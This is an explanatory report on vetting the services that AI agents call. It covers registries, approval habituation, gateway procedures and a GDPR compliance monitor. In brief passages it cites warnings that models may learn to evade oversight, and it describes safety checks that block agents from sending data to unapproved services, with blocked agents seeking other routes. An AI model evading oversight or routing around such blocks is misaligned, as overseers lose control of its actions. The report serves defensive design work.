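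Reid and colleagues compare dealings between two companies' agents to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow common rules. Agents need common rules even for details such as the meaning of a message field. One company may use "authorised" to mean that a manager approved the request, while another uses it to mean that a password check succeeded. A directory can help the two agents find each other, but the companies still need an agreement that defines the word and sets out who bears the loss if they read it differently.

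Even with a good agreement, an organisation whose agent has sent data to another organisation cannot take it back without the other side's cooperation or a court's help, and both work at human speed. In an open environment, organisations can choose to follow common standards and deal mainly with others that do, but nobody can compel the rest to join.

### Two proposals to put a legal person behind every agent

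Blycha and colleagues published the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) in November 2026. Under it, an independent registry would record each agent and the person or company that owns it, and would refuse entries with unclear ownership. The registry's operator would owe duties to a court or regulator. Blycha and colleagues do not want AI companies to run the registry, because those companies would then administer the rules that govern their own products.

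Under AULA, each agent would also carry contracts written both in ordinary legal language and in clauses that software can apply. A program attached to the agent would check each act against those clauses and block any forbidden act. For example, if the skills platform in Singapore had accepted a clause against onward disclosure, the program could stop its agent from sending the CV to a translation service. A service could publish its terms in the same form, and its software would check them against the authority a visiting agent presents.

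Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drafted contract could do more harm than having none. For most acts, the system compares the two parties' records only afterwards, which is too late if they applied different versions of a contract. The parties can require both sides' programs to approve some especially important acts beforehand. They also acknowledge that a contract between two companies does little for an injured outsider, and that an agent's owner can choose not to join the system. AULA has no formal threat model yet. An experiment on a supercomputer to measure how much harm it prevents was under way in November, so the paper's claims that it rules out certain failures describe its design rather than measured results.

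Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, start with the problem of identifying which AI did something. One agent may consist of many copies that exist for only a few minutes, or of several models from different companies. The paper therefore proposes applying the law to a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AI systems. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and an act would count as its own only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate.

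A public registry would store the A-corp's owners, its public keys and the limits on each agent's authority. For example, an agent might have power to commit the company to $10,000 until the end of March. The counterparty's software would check the registry, and a contract for $12,000 would fail the way a card payment over the limit does. Arbel and colleagues also expect the company's property to make its agents more law-abiding, because paying damages would use up resources the agents need for their goals. That prediction depends on how future AI systems respond to incentives, and Arbel and colleagues concede that A-corps alone would not solve the problem of AI systems with bad goals.

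Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check a registry. Agents can lie about their credentials. Some counterparties prefer anonymity, and others would rather not ask. They want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check them, and they suggest joint liability for businesses that fail to check. Governments could begin with finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

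No country has created A-corps, although Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations partly governed by software. In ordinary dealings, the certificate would identify the A-corp but need not reveal the human behind it, much as a shop need not investigate a cardholder. This leaves a gap in sanctions screening, because the Ohio firm does have to investigate owners. The registry would have the owners' names, so it could let a screening program check whether any owner is on a sanctions list without disclosing the names.

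Both proposals would help a court find somebody to hold responsible. The Paris employer could name a company in its records, and under AULA it would perhaps have a contract as well. But the employer could not learn from either registration whether the psychometric test is any good.

### Membership in place of individual approval

People already deal with strangers all day through systems that check members instead of asking each user to approve them.

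When a browser opens a website, it checks a certificate that ties the site's domain to a key. A certificate authority issues the certificate after confirming that the applicant controls the domain. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities their browsers trust, and they require regular audits. Arbel and colleagues point out that computers make billions of these checks a day. But a basic certificate shows only that the applicant controls the domain, so a fraudster imitating a bank can get one as easily as the bank can. Authorities also limit their liability, so a user who loses money through an authority's mistake will seldom recover any of it from them.

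The strong part of this system is its ability to expel authorities that fail. In 2011 intruders obtained false certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and somebody used one to spy on Google users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a much larger authority, after repeated compliance failures.

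Some website certificates also contain a company's legal name and country, which the issuing authority has checked against official records. Few people look at this information, but an agent could read it on every visit. These certificates are one of the few sources of checked legal names that need no new registry, though many sites use free certificates that don't include the name.

EU open banking, the system under which banks must give licensed payment companies access without a contract, requires much more of its members. To get a licence, a company must satisfy a national regulator about its management and security, and hold insurance or a similar guarantee. The regulator has three months to decide on a complete application, and a licence is valid across the EU. If a customer did not authorise a payment, the bank must normally refund them by the end of the next business day. If the payment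 company was responsible, it must then compensate the bank. A regulator can withdraw a company's licence. A bank can also block a company for well-founded reasons, such as suspected fraud, but must report this to the regulator.

Here the law replaces thousands of contracts between banks and payment companies. The payment company also normally decides for itself how to use the data for its service, which makes it a controller under the GDPR, so the bank needs no processor contract with it. The psychometric firm is probably a processor, so the employer would still be required to have a contract with it even if the firm belonged to a similar scheme.

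Card networks rely on a chain of contracts. A traveller who buys a coffee has an agreement with the bank that issued her card, and the café has one with a payment bank called an acquirer. Both banks have agreed to the network's rules, and the acquirer's contract makes the café follow them too. If the café charges her twice, her bank can reverse the payment and claim the money from the acquirer, which claims it from the café. If the café has gone bankrupt, the acquirer bears the loss, so acquirers have a strong reason to examine merchants before admitting them and to watch them afterwards. An acquirer can end a bad merchant's contract and enter the merchant in a shared file, which other acquirers consult before they accept a new merchant. Mastercard's version of the file keeps each entry for five years.

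| System | Who admits members | Who pays for failure | How members leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | Browser makers admit authorities, which certify sites | Usually the user who suffers the loss | Browser makers stop trusting an authority, or an authority revokes a site's certificate |
| EU open banking | National regulators | The bank at first, then the payment company if it was responsible | The regulator withdraws the licence |
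| Card networks | Networks admit banks, which admit merchants | The merchant, or the acquirer if the merchant cannot | The acquirer ends the contract and lists the merchant |
| MCP Registry | Anyone who passes the account or domain test | The deployer bears its own loss | The registry's operators remove the entry |
| Zhang and colleagues' design | The Root admits registries, which admit agents | The design does not cover this | The Root drops a registry, or a registration ends |

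### Which of these features do agent registries have?

Agent registries most resemble the website certificate system. They check that a member controls its name, verify signatures quickly and can remove members. They lack the insurance that open banking requires and the card networks' rule that whoever admits a bad merchant may have to pay for it. A registry that loses nothing by admitting a fraudulent service has less reason to vet applicants carefully, especially if its operator wants to advertise a large number of entries.

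Card payments by agents come closest to having all the features because they build on existing networks. Visa and Stripe have launched agent payment systems similar to Mastercard's Agent Pay. Somebody still has to decide what happens when an agent buys something its owner did not want. Blycha and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by the Emerging Payments Association Asia that the Asia-Pacific region had no agreed standard on who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. They also report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts.

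The card model also works because customers can get their money back. An employer cannot undo the disclosure of a CV, so a registry for services that handle personal data would have to do more before admitting members and rely less on compensation afterwards. It could require every member to sign data protection terms on joining, much as a company can join an existing set of standard contractual clauses. It could also check each member's legal name and country and require insurance. None of this needs new technology, but it would need a body willing to do the work and users or governments willing to pay for it.

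Reid and colleagues see the same gap in identity. The technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials, and nobody has both the standing and the funding to start one. Reid and colleagues compare this with the web before Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that helped make encrypted websites nearly universal.

### How a registry can fail

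An attacker can register many times under different names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. Requiring proof of domain control offers weak protection, because if a domain costs $10 a year, an attacker can set up a hundred apparently unrelated services for $1,000. Tying each agent to a legal owner makes this more expensive, but companies are also cheap to form in many countries, so a careful registry would have to find out who owns them.

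False identities are especially useful for manipulating reputation. A dishonest translation service could register three more agents that each report excellent work by the translator, and an agent looking up its score would see three satisfied customers. The planned NANDA registry would collect reports from agents about accuracy, punctuality and incidents, and Reid and colleagues warn that the same agents could inflate or poison these scores. Language models that summarise such reports also tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues found no working reputation system that both resists false identities and encourages agents to report bad experiences. Even honest scores can mislead, because a highly rated service attracts more work and therefore more ratings, whether or not it is still the best.

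Whoever controls admission can abuse that power. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the Root can cut off a whole registry and everyone in it. Most of the designers work at the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages China's .cn domain. A European company might not want a Chinese body to hold that power, or a Chinese company a European one. OpenAgenet is designed to divide the power. A committee can decide which organisations run the network's services, and each search service may list only agents in approved fields, so one for manufacturing cannot list doctors. Blycha and colleagues want a registrar that is independent of AI companies, but have not settled whether it must also be independent of the companies that operate AULA's checking systems.

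Expelling a member helps only when other members learn of it. If a registry removes a service at noon, a resolver copies the registry's entries once an hour, and an agent keeps its search results for another hour, the agent may go on using the service until almost two o'clock. Website certificates have had this problem for decades. Browsers have often failed to detect revoked certificates, so the industry is making certificates expire sooner. New certificates have been limited to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in March 2029. The NANDA design uses credentials that often last less than five minutes. Reid and colleagues point out that constant renewal suits long-running agents badly, and a registry that goes offline for ten minutes could then stop honest services too.

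There are also too many registries. Goenka and colleagues review half a dozen rivals, find that none covers everything, and propose another. Two unrelated systems, Zhang and colleagues' prototype and Nguyen and Husain's federation, are both called ATI. If one directory expels a service, others may still list it. AGNTCY's directory can import records from MCP and A2A sources, which makes services easier to find but adds no checks beyond the original registry's.

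National borders divide registries further. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will recognise one another's A-corps as they recognise foreign companies, but they expect international coordination to be slow. Open banking shows how quickly recognition can end. Until the end of 2020, British payment companies could use their certificates to reach accounts at banks in the EU. When the Brexit transition period ended, EU law stopped recognising their British licences, so their certificates had to be revoked too, even though the companies and their software had not changed.

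## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

An agent will sometimes need a service that is neither on its deployer's list nor in any registry the deployer trusts. It can then do without the service or escalate, which means pausing the action and passing the decision to a person. Escalation works well for questions the person can answer from the information on the screen, such as whether the task needs the service at all. It is a poor general safeguard because people approve nearly everything when software asks them often, and because some decisions belong to a lawyer, an export specialist or a government office.

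### What should trigger a pause

The AEPD advises organisations to define, when they design a system, which actions need human approval. It lists four kinds: high-impact actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability; irreversible actions, such as sending communications or making payments; unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work; and actions beyond limits set by users, such as purchases above a certain amount. Another reason to pause, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), is that the agent is unsure what the user wants and might spend a lot of effort on the wrong thing.

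The AEPD's four kinds do not mention new counterparties, but they would cover many first dealings with them. Nobody can take back a CV once an agent has sent it to a stranger, and accepting a stranger's terms may create liability. The AEPD also recommends that, where necessary, a user have to take an express action before an agent passes data to third parties.

A new counterparty should always trigger an automatic check, but the agent should ask a person only if the call would also hand over something that matters, such as personal data, money, a password, a controlled drawing or the deployer's agreement to a contract. Newness is a good reason to stop, because nobody at the deployer has identified the company, assessed it or agreed terms with it. But if newness alone were enough, an agent looking up opening hours on thirty unfamiliar websites would ask thirty times, although it reveals almost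 nothing to any of them.

The software should refuse a call outright if no reviewer could lawfully approve it on the spot. The skills platform in Singapore has not signed the standard clauses, so asking the recruiter to approve the call would only invite them to break the law.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that by default blocks the agent from sending data to a service the user never specified. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. The software asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

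The trigger has to work outside the model. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may have learned to evade oversight in training, for instance because evasion was rewarded, and may do so even when its instructions forbid it. A gateway that detects unlisted addresses works whether or not the model asks, but like a list, it cannot catch onward calls.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists two common alternatives to such triggers: approving every consequential action beforehand and reviewing results afterwards. Later review suits a draft report or a program change, which somebody can still correct, but it comes too late to prevent a disclosure.

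### From the pause to the decision

Suppose the Paris recruitment agent finds a psychometric service in Lyon that nobody at the employer knows, and tries to send it an applicant's answers. The gateway stops the call and saves it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system in which the saved copy includes the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment. The system sends a request to the approver named in the tool's policy and gives the agent an estimated waiting time. If the approver agrees, the system restores the saved call and makes it without changes. If the agent wrote the call again instead, it might send data that the approver never saw.

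The agent's request can be a structured object. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a design in which the request contains a question, a set of choices, a recommendation and the facts behind the recommendation. The software computes an identifier from the decision and the choices. If the choices change before the reviewer answers, the identifier changes too, and the software rejects an answer to the old version.

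For the Lyon service, the facts should include the operator's legal name and country, the exact data in the call, the terms on offer and the effects of waiting. The reviewer also needs to see which of these someone has checked and which are the seller's claims.

The agent has read the seller's advertising, which may bias its recommendation. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input to its automatic check so that they cannot lead the check to a bad decision. For the same reason, a human reviewer could see the facts before the recommendation.

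The reviewer often needs more options than yes or no, such as allowing this one call, allowing the service for recruitment tests until June, telling the agent to send less data, or pointing it to an approved substitute. The deployer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it ends the session after repeated blocks. Similarly, if nobody answers a request to use a new counterparty, the agent should treat the request as refused.

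Nannini and colleagues want the record to cover the proposed action, the risk assessment, who received the request, what they decided and why, and the outcome. They argue that without such records a provider can show only that it designed a system for oversight, not that anyone exercised that oversight. A recorded decision may also cover a later request about the same service, so that no one has to decide again.

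### Keeping the rest of the task moving

Pausing to get approval for one call can hold up a whole task. Nannini and colleagues propose that software trace which planned steps depend on one another and suspend only those that need the result of the held action. While the Lyon service waits for approval, the Paris agent can keep checking the applicant's diploma and looking up salaries, but it cannot finish ranking the applicants until it has the test score.

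When the reviewer decides, the software checks each dependent step again before running it, because the applicant may have withdrawn or a certificate may have expired in the meantime. Nannini and colleagues hope that shorter delays will reduce the temptation to cut oversight.

The proposal is easier to apply to a fixed workflow, where a programmer has specified the connections, than to an agent that plans as it goes. A language model chooses its next step based on everything it has read so far, so a step can depend on the missing score in ways a diagram of data flows wouldn't show. For example, the agent might have skipped the diploma check if the applicant's score had been very low. The method also doesn't reduce the time reviewers spend.

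### Telling the other company what an agent may do

The service in Lyon cannot see approvals given inside the employer, so its software cannot determine whether the agent may accept a contract or needs somebody's signature. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose an "authority traffic light" for this. A deployer would choose one of several standard grades of authority for its agent. People would see the grade as a colour, and other companies' software would read it from a certificate or other metadata.

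Limits that the deployer did not disclose would not bind the other company. A contract would fail only if that company knew, or should have known, that the agent had exceeded its authority. Hacker and Holweg would add a statutory list of transactions that agents may conclude only with extra safeguards or not at all. The list could include the sale of core assets and commitments above a set amount, perhaps €1 million.

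The scheme therefore doesn't set a rule for when an agent must consult its owner, although it would help with that. The Lyon service's software could ask for a human signature if it detected that the agent was allowed to request information but not to accept contracts, so either side could start a pause.

Their example is Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. Under the traffic light scheme, the chatbot could have said it had no authority to grant discounts. However, the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, so a notice about authority might not have protected it. The scheme is also of limited use for protecting data, because a court can treat an unauthorised contract as void, but the service will still have the applicant's answers.

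### Do people read the requests?

Most of the evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents ask permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, compared with 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure. This does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. But 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

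Users also grant more freedom as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, so some may have replaced approval with watching. Watching is reasonable for a program under development, but it would not protect an applicant's data, which the agent can send to Lyon before anyone stops it.

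Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and this rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

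Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers had less to lose than a developer at work because the projects weren't their own. Even so, the gap is large enough that routine approval is hard to rely on. A dangerous supplier may also be harder to spot than a dangerous command, because the request can look completely normal.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in real work. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. Some of the rise could be justified if reviewers had learned which agents to trust, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

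Better information in approval requests would help with some mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some cases had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user is agreeing to whatever the script contains. Similarly, a user asked to approve "call WorkStyleTest" would not learn from the request who will receive an applicant's answers.

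Some evidence supports asking less often, about larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans arrive less often and concern what the user wants, so the user has the time and knowledge to object. People may also reject plans over matters of taste, so the difference doesn't measure safety.

Replacing most approval requests with an automatic check did not seem to make Claude Code more dangerous. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also don't measure whether people read the remaining approval requests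 more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

### How many reviewers would a company need?

With an eight-hour working day, the number of reviewers is

reviewers = tasks per day × new counterparties per task × hours per review ÷ 8

Suppose a company's agents carry out 2,000 tasks a day and need a decision about a new counterparty in one task out of twenty. That makes 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 reviews a day. All the inputs in this calculation are illustrative.

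| Time per review | Work per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 17 hours | About 2 |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 12.5 |
| 10 hours | 1,000 hours | 125 |

A reviewer might need only ten minutes to look up a company and skim its terms. Reviewing a service that will process personal data would more plausibly take ten hours of work, and the elapsed time would be longer if the reviewer had to wait for answers from the supplier.

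Even two reviewers would be too few for the short reviews. A hundred ten-minute reviews take 1,000 minutes, but two people have only 960 working minutes a day, so the queue would grow by four requests a day. With three reviewers, and requests arriving at random during working hours, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about five minutes before a review begins. Requests made outside working hours would wait until the office opened.

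A few hard cases can take most of the reviewers' time. If 90 of the 100 reviews take ten minutes each and the other ten take ten hours each, the company needs about 14 reviewers, and the ten hard cases take up 87% of their time. Removing the personal data from a few calls could therefore save more time than speeding up all the easy reviews.

Reusing decisions saves even more of the reviewers' time. Suppose the 100 daily requests are drawn at random from 500 equally likely services, and reviewers decide on each service only once. They would have about 91 services to review on the first day, 15 on the tenth and two on the twentieth. At ten hours per review, the company would need 113 reviewers on the first day, 19 on the tenth and two or three on the twentieth. It would be better to build a list of approved services by reviewing the most likely ones before switching the agents on.

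In practice, agents will need some services only once, so some approvals will never be reused. If ten of the daily requests concern services that no agent ever calls again, the load never falls below ten reviews a day, which requires between 12 and 13 people at ten hours per review. Approvals also have to expire, and rechecking 500 services once a year adds about two reviews per working day.

A stored decision needs the same limits as an entry on a list. Looser matching saves more work but can apply an approval to actions the person did not mean to approve. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automatic check had missed and found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the new action.

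### Agreeing is different from being able to decide

The person using the agent may be willing to approve a service but lack the knowledge to judge it or the authority to accept it. The recruiter in Paris knows whether a work-style test would be useful, but she probably does not know whether the Lyon company's security is good enough for applicants' data, and she may not have authority to sign contracts.

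| Decision | Who can make it | What a click can complete |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task need this service? | The recruiter | The whole decision |
| Is the price acceptable? | Whoever holds the budget | The whole decision |
| Are the processor's guarantees sufficient? | A privacy or security specialist | Only the record of a check that the specialist has made |
| Should the employer accept the processor contract? | Someone with authority to sign for the employer | The signature, once the contract is ready |
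| May a controlled drawing go abroad? | An export specialist, and the government if the drawing needs a licence | Nothing, if the necessary licence is missing |

The recruiter's click may have legal effects that she did not intend. Many legal systems protect a company that reasonably relied on someone's apparent authority, so her employer could be bound by terms that nobody qualified had read.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission, which blocks forbidden actions, from authority, which requires the right person to make an informed decision. A log entry showing that a user clicked "approve" does not show whether she had the authority to do so.

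Under the AEPD's criteria for effective review, reviewers should have the power to change the outcome, the training to understand the system, freedom from pressure to agree, the relevant information, and enough time for each decision. An agent should therefore send its request to a person chosen to suit the question, rather than to whoever started the task.

For processes with a large effect on people's rights, the AEPD suggests that two people check the decision. That would double the number of reviewers, from 125 to 250 in the hardest case above. It would also help less than expected if both reviewers approve by habit. If each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, together they would catch about 25%.

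### Who takes the blame?

The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, which will apply to recruitment systems from December 2027, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26(2), deployers must supply suitable people for this role (*EU AI Act human oversight*).

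Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a person does not have to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues conclude that whether an action needs approval beforehand depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Paris vendor could reasonably decide that a salary lookup needs no approval but that sending test answers to an unknown company does, because the disclosure is irreversible and affects the applicant's right to data protection.

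Melanie Fink, a law professor at Leiden, doubts that a human overseer adds as much protection as people assume. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her concern that officials can be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. Nannini and colleagues report that she calls such a person a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent. The company may then feel free to weaken its other safeguards. The researcher Madeleine Elish had earlier called such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* cites Elish's work in connection with the Act.

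One reply is that somebody has to be answerable. *Better together* argues that human oversight can create accountability where an AI system has no legal liability, and that people can consider individual circumstances. But it finds that the Act only partly implements these aims. The argument is also weaker for a company's choice of supplier than for some other decisions, because the employer is already liable as the controller of the applicant's data. Naming a recruiter as overseer adds little to that liability and could make it easier to blame her internally.

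*The Human Oversight Fallacy* argues for moving from reactive approval to control built into an organisation's structure. For an agent that finds its own suppliers, this could mean a gateway that stops names and addresses from leaving the organisation, even if a person approves the transfer. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to users or human supervisors among the threats to data protection.

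Fink would keep human oversight, but thinks it works best when its purpose is clear and the task suits people. In her view, people are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give an affected person a hearing. So a recruiter could usefully listen to an applicant who objects to a psychometric test, while software checks the supplier's name against a sanctions list.

Good records could also protect the reviewer. A log showing that she had forty seconds and saw only the seller's description is evidence that the employer's process failed. An employer that gave two people the work of 125 could hardly claim that they had enough time for each decision.

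## How do the three fixes compare, and how can they be combined?

Lists of approved services, shared registries and referral to a person have different weaknesses, so a deployer can use one where another falls short. The table compares them on the six functions of approval as of late 2026.

| Function | Allowlist | Federated registry | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Supplied: somebody establishes who the operator is before adding it | Partly supplied: most registries test control of a domain or key, and few check the company | Partly supplied: a reviewer can look the company up, given time |
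| Assess | Supplied, until the service changes | Partly supplied: entry rules vary, and most claims come from the seller | Partly supplied: only a specialist with enough time can judge the service |
| Bind to terms | Supplied, if the contract comes before the entry | Partly supplied: only where members sign terms on joining | Partly supplied: an authorised person can accept published terms but cannot make the other company sign |
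| Notify | Supplied: the privacy notice can name the service before the first call | Missing: an entry tells the applicant nothing | Missing: the reviewer learns who the recipient is, but the applicant does not |
| Record | Supplied: the gateway logs each call under a named entry | Partly supplied: the registry records admissions, but the deployer must log its own calls | Supplied, for the calls that somebody reviewed |
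| Revoke | Supplied: deleting the entry stops later calls, and the contract can require deletion of the data | Partly supplied: expulsion reaches other members after a delay | Partly supplied: the reviewer can refuse the next call but cannot recall the data |

The allowlist does best because people finish the slow jobs, such as assessing the service and signing the contract, before the agent starts. But its column applies only to services that somebody has already reviewed, not to those an agent discovers. An employer that relies on the other two fixes must describe categories of recipients in its privacy notice beforehand and be ready to name the actual recipient later.

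### Speed, cost, newcomers and losses

Software can check a list in about half a millisecond and search a registry in a few hundredths of a second. A person takes minutes at best, and days if the supplier has to answer questions. With a list, the slow step is adding a service to it.

The cost of a list grows with the number of services on it, while the cost of escalation grows with the number of decisions. A registry can spread the cost of one review over many deployers. If 200 deployers each paid €500 to review the same service, they would spend €100,000 in total. A registry could spend €5,000 on one much more thorough review and still save 95%. The saving depends on how far each deployer may rely on the registry's review. Under the GDPR, every controller remains responsible for its own choice of processor.

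A new supplier does worst under lists, because it has to persuade each deployer separately. A registry could make it visible to all of them after a single admission. Escalation is open to any supplier in principle, but a busy reviewer may well prefer a company already on the list to one they have never heard of.

When a fix fails, the deployer usually bears the loss first. For example, under Article 82 of the GDPR, a job applicant harmed by unlawful processing can claim compensation from the employer. If a processor was also responsible, the employer can then recover the processor's share, and a contract made when the processor was added to an allowlist makes this easier. A registry seldom pays for admitting a bad service. A reviewer who approved one may be blamed within the company, but the company remains liable.

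### A combined procedure

The following procedure would run in the gateway, outside the model, before each call leaves.

```
for each outgoing call (service, data, purpose):
    category = classify(data)
    operator = identify(service)    # legal name, country, owners

    if operator or destination is forbidden for this data:
        result = REFUSE
    else if the list covers operator, purpose and category:
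        result = SEND
    else if a trusted registry confirms operator
            and standing terms make this call lawful:
        result = SEND
    else:
        reduced = strip(data)
        if reduced is harmless and still useful:
            result = SEND reduced
        else if somebody could lawfully approve the call now:
            result = that person's answer    # no answer means REFUSE
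        else:
            result = REFUSE, and open a supplier request

    record(call, operator, reason, result)
    set an expiry date for any permission given
```

A service signs standing terms in advance, and they bind it to any deployer that has also accepted them. Most of the saving comes from the order of the steps. The check for forbidden parties comes before the approved list because a company can come under sanctioned ownership after it has been approved. Stripping comes before human review because a program does it in milliseconds, whereas a proper review can take ten hours.

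A company that made 100 calls a day to new counterparties, each needing a ten-hour review, would need 125 reviewers. If stripping settled 60 of the calls and standing terms another 25, the remaining 15 would need about 19 reviewers. These shares are invented. Nineteen reviewers is still a lot, so the company would also have to reuse decisions.

### The Singaporean skills platform

Suppose the Paris recruitment agent has just found the skills platform in Singapore and wants to send it an applicant's CV for grading.

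The gateway first classifies the CV as personal data for recruitment. It then finds the operator's legal name in a registry entry, because the platform's MCP server does not reliably supply it. It gets the shareholders' names from Singapore's company register and screens them all. The screening finds no problems, and no rule specifically forbids sending a CV to this company.

The platform isn't on the employer's list. A trusted registry confirms that the company controls its web domain, but the company has signed no standing terms. Singapore has no adequacy decision either, so the gateway cannot release the CV.

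Next, the gateway tries a smaller request. Perhaps the agent only needs to know how the platform grades five years of Java programming and two years of managing a team. If nobody could link that question to the applicant, no personal data leaves the company. The agent gets the platform's grade in about a second and applies it to the CV. The gateway logs the question and lets the agent ask similar questions for 90 days, unless the tool's definition changes first.

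The platform might insist on the whole CV. The recruiter could not lawfully approve that, so the gateway refuses and opens a supplier request for the employer's privacy specialist. Meanwhile, the agent checks the applicant's diploma and leaves the skills grade blank. If the specialist later completes the assessment and both companies sign the standard contractual clauses, the platform goes on the list and the agent can send the next CV at once.

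With standing terms, such as a set of standard clauses that both companies had already joined, the CV might have been sent on the first attempt, provided the employer had a transfer assessment for this recipient. If the employer's specialist assesses each new member when it joins, the registry is in effect a shared allowlist. Standing terms would save more time with a British processor, because the UK's adequacy decision removes the need for a transfer assessment, and the employer would need only the processor contract and a check of the processor's guarantees.

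None of this lets the gateway check onward calls by the platform's own agent.

### Turning legal duties into checks

This procedure needs software that can recognise what a call contains and apply a legal rule to it. *SARC* (2026) traces how one such rule develops from the AI Act's article on human oversight. An institution first decides what the article means for a particular kind of action and documents that decision. Programmers then turn the decision into a test on the tool's name and the amount of money involved. The software holds any action that meets the test until an operator approves it, and refuses the action if approval doesn't come in time. The test is exact and almost instant, but only people can make the legal decision behind it.

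Rules about personal data are harder to check because an agent's messages and tool arguments are in ordinary language. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents a monitor called C-Trace, which first turns the agent's run into a sequence of events of six types: a user's message, the assistant's message, a tool call, a tool's reply, a consent and an erasure request. The monitor labels each event with the categories of personal data in it and the purposes it serves. The deployer writes a policy beforehand that gives each tool a purpose and lists the data each purpose needs.

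C-Trace checks four GDPR duties against the trace. In the example of a shop's customer service agent, they work like this:

- **Consent.** The agent may not send a marketing email unless the trace already contains a consent to marketing. A customer who writes that she consented yesterday does not create one, because only the shop's own opt-in system can.
- **Purpose limitation.** The agent may not export data for analytics if the policy never declared that purpose.
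- **Data minimisation.** A refund needs an email address and an order number, so the agent may not add a date of birth.
- **Erasure.** Once a customer has asked for deletion, no later event may disclose her details.

Under the third rule, if C(e) is the set of data categories in a tool call e, and N(p) is the set needed for purpose p, then C(e) must lie within the union of N(p) over all the call's purposes. When a call breaks a rule, the monitor either blocks it or removes the offending data and checks the call again. The monitor logs every event, including blocked ones.

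Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents, each with 400 dialogues designed to cause violations. They used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and set it up never to refuse, so that the results would measure the monitor alone.

| Agent | Violations without the monitor, in 400 dialogues | Missed when 10% of labels are absent | Missed when 50% of labels are absent | Harmless dialogues flagged when 10% of labels are spurious |
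|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 299 | up to 5% | up to 38% | 16% |
| Airline desk | 238 | up to 7% | up to 37% | 8% |
| Medical records | 248 | up to 12% | up to 48% | 2% |
| Bank onboarding | 248 | up to 10% | up to 60% | 0% |

Each "up to" figure is for whichever of the four duties had the worst result. With perfect labels, the monitor missed no violations and flagged no harmless dialogues. That mostly confirms that the rules work as written, since a correctly labelled violation breaks a rule by definition. A comparison with Microsoft Presidio, a tool that looks for personal data in one message at a time, is more useful. Presidio stopped many requests for excessive data but almost none of the false claims of consent, because it does not track what happened earlier. C-Trace typically checked its rules in about two millionths of a second per event.

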